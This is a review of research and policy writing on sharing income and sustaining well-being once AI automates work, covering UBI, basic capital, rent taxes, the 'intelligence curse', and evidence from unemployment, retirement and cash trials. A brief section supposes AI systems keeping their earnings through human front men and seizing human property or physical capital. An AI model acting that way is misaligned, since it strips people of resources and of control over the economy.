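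Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, ask how a society should divide work and income as machines take over production. They imagine a planner who wants to maximize the sum of everyone's well-being. In their model, people value consumption and free time, and an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. At first, the model treats work only as lost free time.

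An extra dollar does the most good for whoever has the least, so the planner gives everyone the same income. The planner assigns the work to the people who produce the most per hour. Everyone enjoys free time equally, so the least productive people add more to total well-being by taking time off than by working.

Suppose one person could produce $40,000 a year by working every available hour and another could produce $100,000, and that each person's well-being is the sum of the logarithms of consumption and free time. Without machines, a planner who maximizes their combined well-being has the first person work 12.5% of the available time and the second 65%, and each consumes $35,000 a year. The first person stops working once machines bring in $20,000 a year. The second stops once machines bring in $200,000, and each then consumes $100,000. If both people were half as productive, they would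 stop working when machines brought in $10,000 and $100,000, respectively.

Until both have stopped working, the more productive person is worse off, because she has the same income and less free time, so in real life she would have a good reason to hide her abilities. Korinek and Juelfs accept that their benchmark ignores such problems of incentives and information. It also depends on counting everyone's well-being equally, but justifying current American inequality would require giving much more weight to the well-being of richer people. An American at the 90th percentile consumes about four times as much as one at the 10th. On a common assumption about how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people consume more, a planner would choose that gap only if he cared 16 times as much about the richer person.

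When Korinek and Juelfs add job satisfaction to their model, the first people to stop working are those who produce little and dislike their work. Someone who enjoys her job enough keeps it even if she produces nothing. They cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85% of employees worldwide were not engaged at work, and suggest that such people would give up their jobs for less than their wages. The survey is limited evidence for this, since a disengaged employee may still value her colleagues and routine. In the model, there is a case for subsidising jobs if people underestimate how much they benefit from work, or if their work benefits others.

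In a market, by contrast, people with savings could stop working, while people without them would have to continue however little they produced, and would starve if wages fell below subsistence. The median American family's wealth equals only about two years of its income. Korinek and Juelfs therefore favour a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In their model, it also helps those who keep working, because wages rise when fewer people compete for jobs. That benefit would disappear once the price of compute set wages, because firms could use compute to replace anyone who left, at the same cost.

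When they wrote, paying every American $1,000 a month would have taken almost all federal revenue. They would start with a small payment and tie it to the part of national income that does not come from work. If income per person is $90,000 and labour receives 60% of it, a payment set at 5% of the remainder is $1,800 a year. If income per person then rises fivefold and labour's share drops to 5%, the payment grows to about $21,000 a year without new legislation.

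A national scheme does nothing for people in countries with little AI income to tax. Giving everyone in the world $100 a year would have cost $790 billion, about what the ten highest-earning companies made in 2021. Korinek and Juelfs note that no institution can currently raise that much money across borders.

### How much control each scheme gives

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing income by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. Free public services differ from a basic income mainly in how much choice people have about what to consume, so they give citizens no more control over capital.

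| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | Private owners, under laws that voters can influence |
| Universal basic services | Free housing, food, health care and so on | The same |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends, or services that the dividends pay for | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Income-producing assets such as shares | Each citizen, as a shareholder |
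| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Assets, and a device that can shut them down | Each citizen, physically |

If a company moves abroad, a government that only taxes it may lose the revenue, but a shareholder still receives dividends. Alaska's sovereign wealth fund already pays cash to residents, and Norway's helps to fund public services. Trammell and Ho add that a democratic government voting with a large block of shares might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders could.

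Trammell and Ho give several possible reasons for the state to give people capital instead of cash they could use to buy shares. People used to living on wages might save too little, and a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot. Widespread ownership could also protect people other than the owners by making it harder for a few rich people to dominate everyone else. But people can sell what the state gives them, so *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends making basic capital non-transferable, much as Korinek and Stiglitz would do with land.

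### Taxes that would still work

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed funding payments to every citizen by requiring large companies to give shares to a public fund. Most governments, however, would start with their existing taxes, and taxes on wages would raise almost nothing if wages were only a tiny share of national income.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) look for taxes that could replace them without discouraging production. They distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is just enough to persuade someone to make it, from economic rent, which is any return above that. If investors need 5% and a project pays 20%, the other 15 percentage points are rent, and taxing only those would not deter anyone from investing.

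A tax can separate the two if companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once and later pay tax on everything it brings in. At a rate of 40%, deducting a $100 investment saves a profitable company $40, so it puts in only $60 of its own money. If the project brings in $105, the government takes $42 and the company keeps $63, still a 5% return. If it brings in $120, the government takes $48 and the company keeps $72, still a 20% return. In effect the government owns 40% of the project. The method works only if the government bears its share of losses. Korinek and Lockwood also warn that a successful company's high return may be a reward for the risk that it would fail.

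Land is the standard example of an asset that governments can tax without reducing its supply. But natural resources account for less than 5% of income today, so even a 100% tax on that income, shared equally, would give each person less than 5% of the average income. The tax would raise more if growth made land as scarce as some models with fixed resources predict.

Governments could also tax windfalls. Korinek and Juelfs argue that if AI lowers wages, the owners of something other than labor must gain more than they expected, and a tax on that unexpected gain cannot discourage investments they have already made. Repeating the tax would work less well, because investors would come to expect it. Companies can also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause, but such promises can later change. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, Drago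 and Laine (2025) point out that OpenAI's original structure would have passed profits above a set limit on to the world, and that the company later moved to lift the limit.

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on consumption to become the main source of revenue while people still do most of the consuming. A constant rate does not favour spending now over spending later, and it taxes existing wealth when the owner spends it. But an owner who keeps reinvesting pays very little. If two families each earn $100,000 from $1 million of capital, a 20% tax on spending collects $2,000 from the one that saves 90% of its income and $10,000 from the one that saves half. Zvi similarly objects that taxing human consumption leaves out AI and so speeds up the loss of human influence.

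Taxes on AI could fall on software or hardware, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that hardware will be the better target. Once AI can do every essential task, its software can run on whatever computers and robots exist, so the hardware is scarce and its owners receive nearly all the income. A tax on tokens, the units of text by which companies measure AI use, would then raise a shrinking share of national income. A company that kept the best model to itself might still charge a lot for it, which would make a token tax more useful. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers use them. They would delay taxes on compute and robots until AI absorbs much of what the economy produces, because those taxes discourage investment.

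### Why governments might stop paying

Even a well-designed tax needs a government that wants to spend the money on its people. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people make them money or could remove them from power. A state funded by workers' taxes gains from good schools and fair courts because they make workers more productive, but one funded by taxes on AI companies gains more from data centres and power stations. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine think nobody in power would have a reason to fund the schools.

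They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that is said to afflict rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or minerals. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

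*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and others, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Today companies produce coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they work. As AI systems earn and spend more, companies will increasingly produce what those systems need. In a mild version, people live well but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In a severe one, companies stop producing land- or energy-intensive goods for people because AI systems pay more for the same resources. Digital entertainment could still stay cheap.

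Redistribution would help with lost income but would make people more dependent on the state. Governments that once needed citizens' taxes would instead supply citizens' incomes. They would also need fewer human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, because a company or country that kept people in charge could lose ground to rivals that did not.

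Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI to fund a basic income might fall behind other countries. The tax needed may be modest, though. If output has grown tenfold and the population has not changed, giving everyone today's average income would take 10% of output.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit's include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People act on what they expect, as depositors do when they withdraw their money from a bank they believe is about to fail. If people expect AI to make them powerless, they may organise against it long before it does, so they are unlikely to lose power without serious opposition. That opposition could still fail. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and strikes only hurt employers who still need workers.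 Jedlička's objection is therefore most encouraging if people act early.

### Evidence from oil states and pensions

The record of rentier states is mixed. Drago and Laine's first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The country is a poor test of their argument because minerals still in the ground earn a government nothing and it has suffered long wars.

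They quote a more useful comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

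Resource income alone therefore does not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog attribute welfare states like Oman's to a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear from revolt and could withdraw the benefits it had conceded.

According to Drago and Laine, research by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and its wealth fund now holds over $300,000 per person. This is evidence against the claim that a government must become corrupt if its income doesn't come from workers. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and even the worst oil states need human soldiers and officials,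 so no existing country shows how a government behaves when it needs neither its people's taxes nor their work.

Trammell and Ho instead point to the large payments that essentially every developed country makes to elderly and disabled people, whose labour employers don't consider very valuable. If governments supported only people who were economically useful, these payments would not exist.

Pensions and disability benefits show that recipients do not have to be productive themselves. However, most pensioners worked for decades, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old. Anyone can become disabled or have a disabled child, so support for disabled people also works as insurance for those who pay. Someone who owns a great deal of AI capital does not need insurance against losing a job. People disabled from birth are a better test, since they never paid in, but they are a small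 minority whose relatives work and vote. After full automation, most of the population could depend on a small group of owners.

Trammell and Ho think such payments could still last if the owners enforced them on one another. Today, when one rich person evades tax, the others in effect punish him by funding a legal system that makes him pay, and any who stopped funding it would face the same punishment. They admit that a shock could disrupt this arrangement. By the same logic, owners could agree to give generously to everyone else without any government, but they know of nobody who proposes to rely on that.

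### Whether property would hold

Universal basic capital gives people lasting income only while courts enforce their claims to their shares, even if it looks safer than a benefit that a parliament can cut. Zvi criticises Trammell and Patel for assuming that courts will always enforce such claims, even for owners who have vast fortunes and contribute nothing. He notes that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often lost their property, and he expects the same to happen to people who contribute neither work nor military strength.

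He also thinks there is a dilemma over whether AI systems should be allowed to own property. They will find it hard to trade if they cannot own anything, but if they can, they will end up with the capital even if nobody breaks the law. They might also agree to respect one another's property while taking ours.

One reply is that property rights already do not depend on the owner's usefulness. Courts protect the property of babies who inherit houses and retired people who live on dividends. Other owners support this because they want the same rules for themselves. Zvi mentions a proposal by Guive Assadi to give AIs property so that they too have a stake in the legal system. The reply is weaker if owners can take one group's property without endangering their own, as they often have.

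Trammell and Ho's last scheme gives citizens kill switches that are meant to work without a court. If robots did all the work, citizens could switch some of them off, much as workers go on strike. Trammell and Ho present this as an extreme case and warn that it would carry immense risks if governments built it badly. Someone could also use a switch that stops a power station as a weapon, and an AI able to seize people's property might well be able to disable their switches.

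If a small group of people stayed in control, Zvi expects it would probably share some of its wealth with people who had no capital, since keeping everyone comfortable would cost so little of it. He calls this charity, whether it comes from governments or individuals, because the recipients would have no way to insist on it.

### When AI keeps what it earns

Most redistribution schemes assume that people receive the income from AI and then decide how to divide it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also considers a scenario in which AI systems control what they earn. Companies might give them this control to stay competitive, or AI systems might take it, perhaps by acting through human front men.

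People could then fall far behind without losing anything they already had. Suppose they start with 99% of the economy and their part grows by 3% a year, while the AI part grows by 20%. After 50 years, people would have more than four times their original income but less than 5% of the total. Inequality among people might fall, because they would no longer own the fastest-growing fortunes. A government that tracked only the Gini coefficient among people would therefore miss the decline in their share of the economy.

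Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI's capital directly in this situation. A higher tax now would leave less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. With that tax, capital that would otherwise grow by 30% a year grows by roughly 26%, and the yearly payment to people increases about tenfold in a decade.

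This would make people very rich, provided AI systems paid the tax. If AI instead disregarded human property and took over all the physical capital, then according to *Redistributive Policies*, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant".

### What would settle the disagreement

People who expect transfers to last would have to show either what recipients could do if the payments stopped, or that owners would keep paying because each would lose by being the first to stop. Recipients' refusal to work or fight would no longer matter, and their votes would protect them only if the officials and machines that run the state carried out the result.

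People who expect transfers to collapse would have to show that established democracies treat citizens worse as they depend less on those citizens' taxes and labour. Masi and Ricciuti's findings so far suggest otherwise. People who expect a collapse would also have to explain why governments or owners would risk unrest to save what might be a tenth of output or less. The best explanation would probably be that automated police had removed the risk.

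Zvi's doubts about property also depend on whoever controlled the machines, human or AI, gaining more by seizing other people's property than they would lose by making their own less secure.

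## What is known about people who live without paid work

If the payments did last, people in a fully automated economy could be well off without a job. But consumption is only one part of welfare, and nobody has observed a rich society where hardly anyone works for pay. The evidence comes from people who lost their jobs, retired, won a lottery or took part in a cash experiment. Most of them lived among others who still worked, and many could have gone back to work themselves, so their experience is an imperfect guide to life in a fully automated economy.

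### Losing a job

The classic study of unemployment comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there to record how people lived after the closure. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed fewer library books, and many men could hardly say how they had spent the day. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman who missed more than the wage from her factory job, saying that shut up alone at home, "one isn't really alive."

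Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides a wage. It structures the day, brings regular contact with people outside the family, involves workers in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society and keeps them active. People can find any of these elsewhere, but a job supplies all five whether or not the worker seeks them.

Marienthal cannot show how much of the harm came from losing these things, because the villagers also became very poor. Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, are better at separating the two effects. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used a 15-year survey of more than 24,000 Germans. People became less satisfied with their lives when they lost their jobs, and on average they had not fully recovered even after finding new ones. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*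 (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) found that lost income explained only a small part of the harm to unemployed German men.

The rest of the harm doesn't necessarily come from having nothing to do. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy if their partner was also out of work or if unemployment in their region was high. Jahoda's account doesn't obviously predict this, since a neighbour's unemployment doesn't structure one's own day. A better explanation would be that unemployed people feel less shame when others are also out of work, or that they have more company during working hours.

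### Chosen and forced retirement

Retired people also live without paid work, but nobody expects them to look for it. Korinek and Stiglitz say that most people find a meaningful life after retirement, and take this as a sign that jobs have good substitutes. They offer no data, and how people fare depends on whether they chose to retire. *Retirement and Subjective Well-Being* (Bonsang and Klein, 2012) found that Germans who chose to retire were about as satisfied with their lives as before. They enjoyed their free time more but were less happy with their income. Those who had to retire became less satisfied overall.

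When unemployed people reach retirement, their income and daily routine change little, but they become pensioners. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that their life satisfaction rose markedly, while that of people who retired from a job changed little. This is probably the best evidence that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect.

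We can learn little from contented pensioners about a 25-year-old who will never have a career. Pensioners can look back on decades of work, and most of their friends retire at about the same age. They may also feel that they have earned their rest.

### Paid work against equal cash in a refugee camp

People who lose a job usually lose its wage too. Hussam and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who live in camps in Bangladesh and cannot legally take formal jobs there. In the previous month, 11% of participants had worked, and 78% met the threshold for depression on a standard screening test.

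The researchers randomly divided 745 adults into three groups for eight weeks. The control group received $0.60 a week for answering a short survey. The cash group answered the same survey for $5.30 a week, probably enough to double what they could consume. The work group earned the same $5.30, on average, for three days' work a week. Four times a day, each worker walked around the neighbourhood and marked on a picture sheet what 15 neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day in total.

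The main outcome was an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 and cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 SD more depressed than those who had not. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, so the result is unlikely to reflect only a wish to please the interviewers. Cash did significantly raise life satisfaction.

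At the end, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week. About 70% were willing to do it for nothing. Most of these still preferred unpaid work when they could instead have had $2.50, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, for answering a brief survey. (The working paper's text implies that about 55% of all workers made this choice, while its abstract gives 66%.)

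The experiment gives only mixed support to Jahoda's list. Some workers received a calendar showing all their working days in advance, but this structure made no difference to their well-being. Workers had only slightly more conversations than the cash group, and the additional ones took place on their days off. The clearest effect was on how workers saw their standing in their families. They ranked themselves 0.17 SD higher against the relative they most respected than the cash group did.

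Men accounted for nearly all of this difference. Work raised their sense of their value to the family and cash alone lowered it, whereas women gained from both. Hussam and colleagues suggest that men who see themselves as breadwinners may find a handout demeaning. If so, these men benefited from the job partly because it let them be breadwinners, a role that would disappear if everyone's income came from machines.

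Having a job was not enough by itself to maintain well-being. Among people who still had a job, reported well-being was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each day since they had last worked.

Because idleness was normal in the camp, the benefit of work cannot come mainly from escaping the shame of being the only one without a job. The camp resembles a world without work more closely than a German or British town does in this respect, but it is a very poor model in others. The refugees were destitute, had fled mass violence and could not move freely, so they had few other ways to feel useful. The job was also unusually pleasant, with short hours and an employer who never threatened to dismiss anyone. Losing it did the workers no visible harm, since they still reported less stress than the control group six weeks after it ended, but they had always known that it would last two months.

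### Lottery winners mostly keep working

A lottery prize gives people money without taking away their jobs. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after they had won or, in some cases, lost. They received 3,362 responses and compared people within groups where only chance determined the size of the prize.

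Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was small but showed no sign of fading over the years. The estimates for happiness and mental health were less than half as large and could be due to chance. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to come from feeling financially secure. Winners may also have been happier with their spare time, although that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

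Swedish lottery winners did not generally give up work because of their prize. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, found that winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower, but only modestly. According to J-PAL's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Labor Supply?*, a married winner earned about 1 krona less for every 100 won, and the winner's spouse about half a krona less.

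Few of the winners were rich enough to stop working, so the study doesn't show that people value work enough to keep their jobs after becoming rich. Lindqvist and colleagues put the typical household's remaining lifetime income at about $1.4 million, and only eight of their respondents had won more than $1 million. The study is therefore good evidence that unearned money does no lasting harm to people who mostly carry on as before, but it provides little evidence about people who stop working altogether.

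### Basic income trials

Monthly payments are more like the transfers that economists propose for an automated economy than lottery prizes are. OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, ran an unusually detailed trial of such payments in the US states of Texas and Illinois. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

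In a study of cash payments by Vivalt and colleagues, recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and the share of them in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar paid out, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise or improving their skills.

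In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the control group. In the second year the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower, though not significantly. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found the same pattern for stress and mental health in the same trial. They could rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations over the three years.

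A German trial gave a very different result. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years from spring 2021. The researcher Jürgen Schupp reports in *Debunking the social hammock myth*, an interview on the website of the advocacy group UBIE, that mental health improved by 0.347 standard deviations, life satisfaction by 0.417 and sense of purpose by 0.250. He says these gains remained stable throughout the trial. By March 2026 the researchers had found that the improvement in well-being lasted at least 18 months after the payments ended.

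The German estimate for mental health is about 12 times the largest improvement consistent with the American data. With only 122 recipients, chance could easily move the German figure by 0.1 SD, but that is far too little to explain the gap. The recipients' circumstances probably matter more. Frankfurt School (2025) describes the German participants as working people with net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, whereas Pathways to Work reports that 42% of the American participants had no job at the start. The German payment was worth between 46% and 109% of recipients' net income, and they saved about 37% of the payment, while the Americans saved very little.

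DW reports that the German recipients also kept working about 40 hours a week, although more of them changed jobs or began to study. They were therefore employed when they felt a greater sense of purpose. The money may have let them choose work they liked better. That is an argument for a basic income now, but it is not evidence about life after jobs have gone.

The wider set of American trials is no more informative about life without work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but only four of those pilots had 500 or more recipients. Landry's *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report* (2024) reviewed pilots lasting 9 to 36 months and found limited signs of better physical or mental health.

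In poorer countries, giving people cash tends to make them work more. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, describes a review of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes that found clear gains in labour supply, income and psychological well-being. This is likely because a poor farmer or trader can use the money to buy tools or stock, which would not help if machines could undercut everything he sold.

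### How a world without work would differ

Today's evidence is too pessimistic because unemployment carries a stigma. If almost nobody had a job, being without one would no longer mark a person as a failure. The gain that unemployed Germans experienced on becoming pensioners suggests that this could matter a great deal. But the stigma might take a generation to fade. Korinek and Stiglitz mention the view that people draw dignity from work only because labour has been scarce. Even if that is right, a man who grew up expecting to support a family may feel useless when AI takes his job.

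Forecasts based on unemployment also overstate the harm of living without paid work if transfers or dividends replace wages, because unemployed people lose income as well as work. Marienthal is the extreme case, since its people lost their livelihood. Adjusting for current income reduces this bias in modern data, but it may miss the fear of running out of money later. If transfers were small or unreliable, the financial harm would remain, and the evidence from unemployment would be a better guide.

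Someone without a job today has free weekdays when most of his friends are working, and few clubs or classes cater for healthy adults on a Tuesday morning. People need not be lonely in this way if most others are also out of work, so this evidence again makes the forecast too gloomy. But a bored lottery winner or pensioner today can often find some paid work, and many recipients of a basic income never left their jobs. People in an automated economy might not have that option, so the contentment of these groups today may make the forecast too optimistic.

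Short trials almost certainly understate how many people would stop working if the income were permanent. Someone who quits his job for a three-year payment has to find another when it ends, and the gap may count against him. Short trials could either overstate or understate the effect on well-being. The American gains vanished after a year, so shorter trials may show gains that would not last. But recipients may also worry about the day the money stops, and a permanent income would spare them that. The Swedish prizes suggest that lasting wealth can produce a small but lasting gain in well-being.

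People who choose to retire early or cut their hours are likely to be those who expect to enjoy it, so their experience is better than that of people whose jobs disappear. But the refugee experiment probably overstates the benefit of work for people in rich countries, because a few hours of simple work may matter much more to someone confined to a camp than to someone with money, friends and the freedom to travel.

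People with a secure income in a society where few others work would probably be less miserable than today's unemployed. But they would probably be less satisfied than people who chose to retire, especially if they were young or belonged to the first generation to lose its jobs.

### Whether to subsidise jobs or pay cash

Korinek and Stiglitz's case for subsidising jobs holds only if workers get something from work besides pay. If they do not, cash is better because it leaves people free to use their time as they like. The refugee experiment seems to favour jobs, since the same $5.30 a week helped people who earned it much more than people who were simply given it.

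But a benefit to the worker is not enough to justify a subsidy. Suppose a government can give a woman $20,000 a year, either as a grant or as extra pay for a job that produces $1,000 of output. The job takes time and effort that she values at $3,000, but the company of coworkers and the sense of being useful are worth $5,000 to her. If she receives the grant and an employer offers her the job for $1,000, she will take it, because it leaves her $3,000 better off. The subsidy would give her the same job and the same income. If the company and sense of usefulness are worth nothing to her, she will stay at home with the grant, but with the subsidy she would take a job whose output is worth less than her time and effort.

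This is why Korinek and Juelfs would subsidise work only if people underestimate what it does for them or if it also benefits others, for example by making society more stable. They add that people might find it hard to agree on how large these benefits are.

The refugees do not seem to have underestimated the benefits, at least once they had tried the job, since more than half gave up money to keep it. They had lacked an employer, and a basic income does not create one. If firms in an automated economy would not take people on even for free, a government that wanted people to have the choice of working would have to pay firms to employ them or organise the work itself. Everyone could receive a basic income whether or not they worked, and those who wanted such jobs could do them for little or no extra pay. Hussam and colleagues did not test this combination, and it might suit the women in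 their experiment better than the men, because some of the men seem to have needed to earn the money themselves.

The camp job offers some hope that work created for the worker's sake can still help him. The researchers designed it for their experiment, but they gave it a believable purpose by telling the workers that aid organisations needed better information about how refugees spent their time. People might feel differently about counting their neighbours if they knew that a camera could do it better. The effect on family standing might also be weaker if everyone had such a job, since only a handful of people in each camp neighbourhood had one.

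Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that in the long run society would do better to find other ways of providing what jobs now provide. None of these experiments tests that idea, because none compares a job with an unpaid activity that offers similar company and responsibility. None compares paid work with an equal income without work over several years in a rich country either, so the case for subsidising jobs in rich countries rests mostly on an eight-week experiment in a refugee camp.

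## Purpose and identity when human effort is not needed

A retired nurse no longer has a job, but her daughter still relies on her to look after the grandchildren, and she still has to exercise to stay fit. If a robot became a better childminder than she is, her family would no longer need her help. If a treatment kept her fit while she slept, she would not need to make an effort even for her own sake.

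Losing a job, losing one's usefulness to others, and losing any need for effort are different losses, though people often confuse them. Evidence from unemployment and retirement is mostly about the first. AGI would also threaten people's usefulness, but removing every need for effort would take technology well beyond AGI.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes made the best-known forecast of a life with little work in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would rise four- to eightfold in a century, which requires growth of only 1.4–2.1% a year. People would then have met their absolute needs, which they feel regardless of how others are doing. Their relative needs, for things that make them feel superior to others, might never be satisfied. He expected most people to choose more free time but still need some work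 to be content, so they would share out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week.

John Maynard Keynes called the question of how to use freedom from economic need humanity's "permanent problem", and he dreaded it. Evolution had shaped people to struggle for a living, and they might have only a few decades to lose the habit. He thought most of the rich people around him had failed disastrously at living without duties or ties, but that everyone else would learn to do better.

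Keynes was right about output. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found American output per person on course for the eightfold rise Keynes predicted. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British output per person in 2011 at just over five times its 1931 level. The average American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but it was still 38.5 hours in 2012.

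Friedman mainly blames inequality. The median American family's income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but only 0.3% a year after that, so most families were not on course to become eight times richer. The working week stopped shrinking at about the same time as income growth slowed. He doubts that more pleasant jobs explain the change, because workers had been leaving farms and factories for offices long before 1970.

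The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts more weight on relative needs. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he says that "greed has triumphed over sloth" and that people spend much of their extra income on luxuries to keep up with their neighbours. This probably explains part of why people still work long hours, but not why the decline in hours stopped when it did. Rich countries also made different choices. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, notes that Americans work significantly more than western Europeans, although productivity is similar.

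Keynes's prediction about working hours looks less mistaken if we count work over a whole lifetime. Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work, compared with 22.8% in 2011. Most of the extra free time comes in retirement, and people have to work long hours beforehand to pay for it.

All these explanations depend on an extra hour of work earning something worth having. Under full automation, it might earn almost nothing. As Bostrom told Clearer Thinking, a person can want a bigger yacht but have no way to earn the money for it if AI does everything better and more cheaply. Keynes's mistaken prediction about working hours is therefore little reason to expect that people will keep working. His worry about leisure remains largely untested, because few people have had so much of it before old age.

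### Whether anyone would miss us

Restrepo ends his account of wages under AGI by saying that work has given people the sense that others would miss them. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but with AGI "we would not be missed."

If output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour, halving the workforce lowers output by about 37%, even if nothing else goes wrong. In Restrepo's model, the contributions of people and machines are added together, so halving the workforce lowers output by only about 0.5% if labour receives 1% of income.

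However, the same model is partly reassuring, because an engineer's work keeps its value no matter how much the rest of the economy grows. Few individuals today matter to the whole economy either. When a good teacher resigns, her pupils miss her but national output does not change. Restrepo thinks that jobs in hospitality, live performance and similar fields could remain meaningful. This reassurance fails if employing people costs more than they produce, as Steve Newman fears, because then a worker would be a burden even to her own employer.

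The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a harsher prediction in *Homo Deus* (2016), warning of a "useless class" of people who are unemployable, not just unemployed. He meant useless to the economic and political system, not to friends and family. His warning is therefore mainly about power, like Drago and Laine's fear that governments will neglect people they do not need.

Harari has also suggested that people can find meaning without being economically useful. In *The meaning of life in a world without work* (2017), he points to ultra-Orthodox men in Israel who study scripture all their lives instead of taking jobs, and who report high life satisfaction. They live on subsidies and their wives' wages. But these men believe their study matters enormously, and their neighbours honour them for it, and a government would find it much harder to create such a belief than to replace a wage.

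### What workers want to keep

Losing a job would not affect everyone's sense of self equally. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Their Jobs* (2023), 39% of workers said their job was extremely or very important to their overall identity, while 27% said it was not too or not at all important. For the second group, losing the income might be much worse than losing the role.

AI can change a person's work without ending the job. Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals for *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), and they typically hoped to hand over routine tasks and keep the ones that define their profession. Employers may not divide the work that way, because they will automate whatever is cheapest to automate. An illustrator might lose the drawing, which is why she chose the job, and keep the invoices and phone calls. The study did not follow the same workers over time,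 so it does not show whether people come to identify with the tasks that remain.

### Achievement when a machine could do better

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles at the board game Go, retired in 2019. He had lost 4–1 to the computer program AlphaGo in 2016, and said that he would not be at the top even if he were the number one player. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) see his despair as a warning about what automation could do to work.

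Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far it was due to the person rather than luck, how much effort and stress it took, and how freely the person took it on. An engineer who designs a car for robots to build still does the creative part. A worker who assembles a car to an algorithm's design contributes less, so he has less of an achievement to be proud of even if he keeps his job and his wage. They call this loss an achievement gap.

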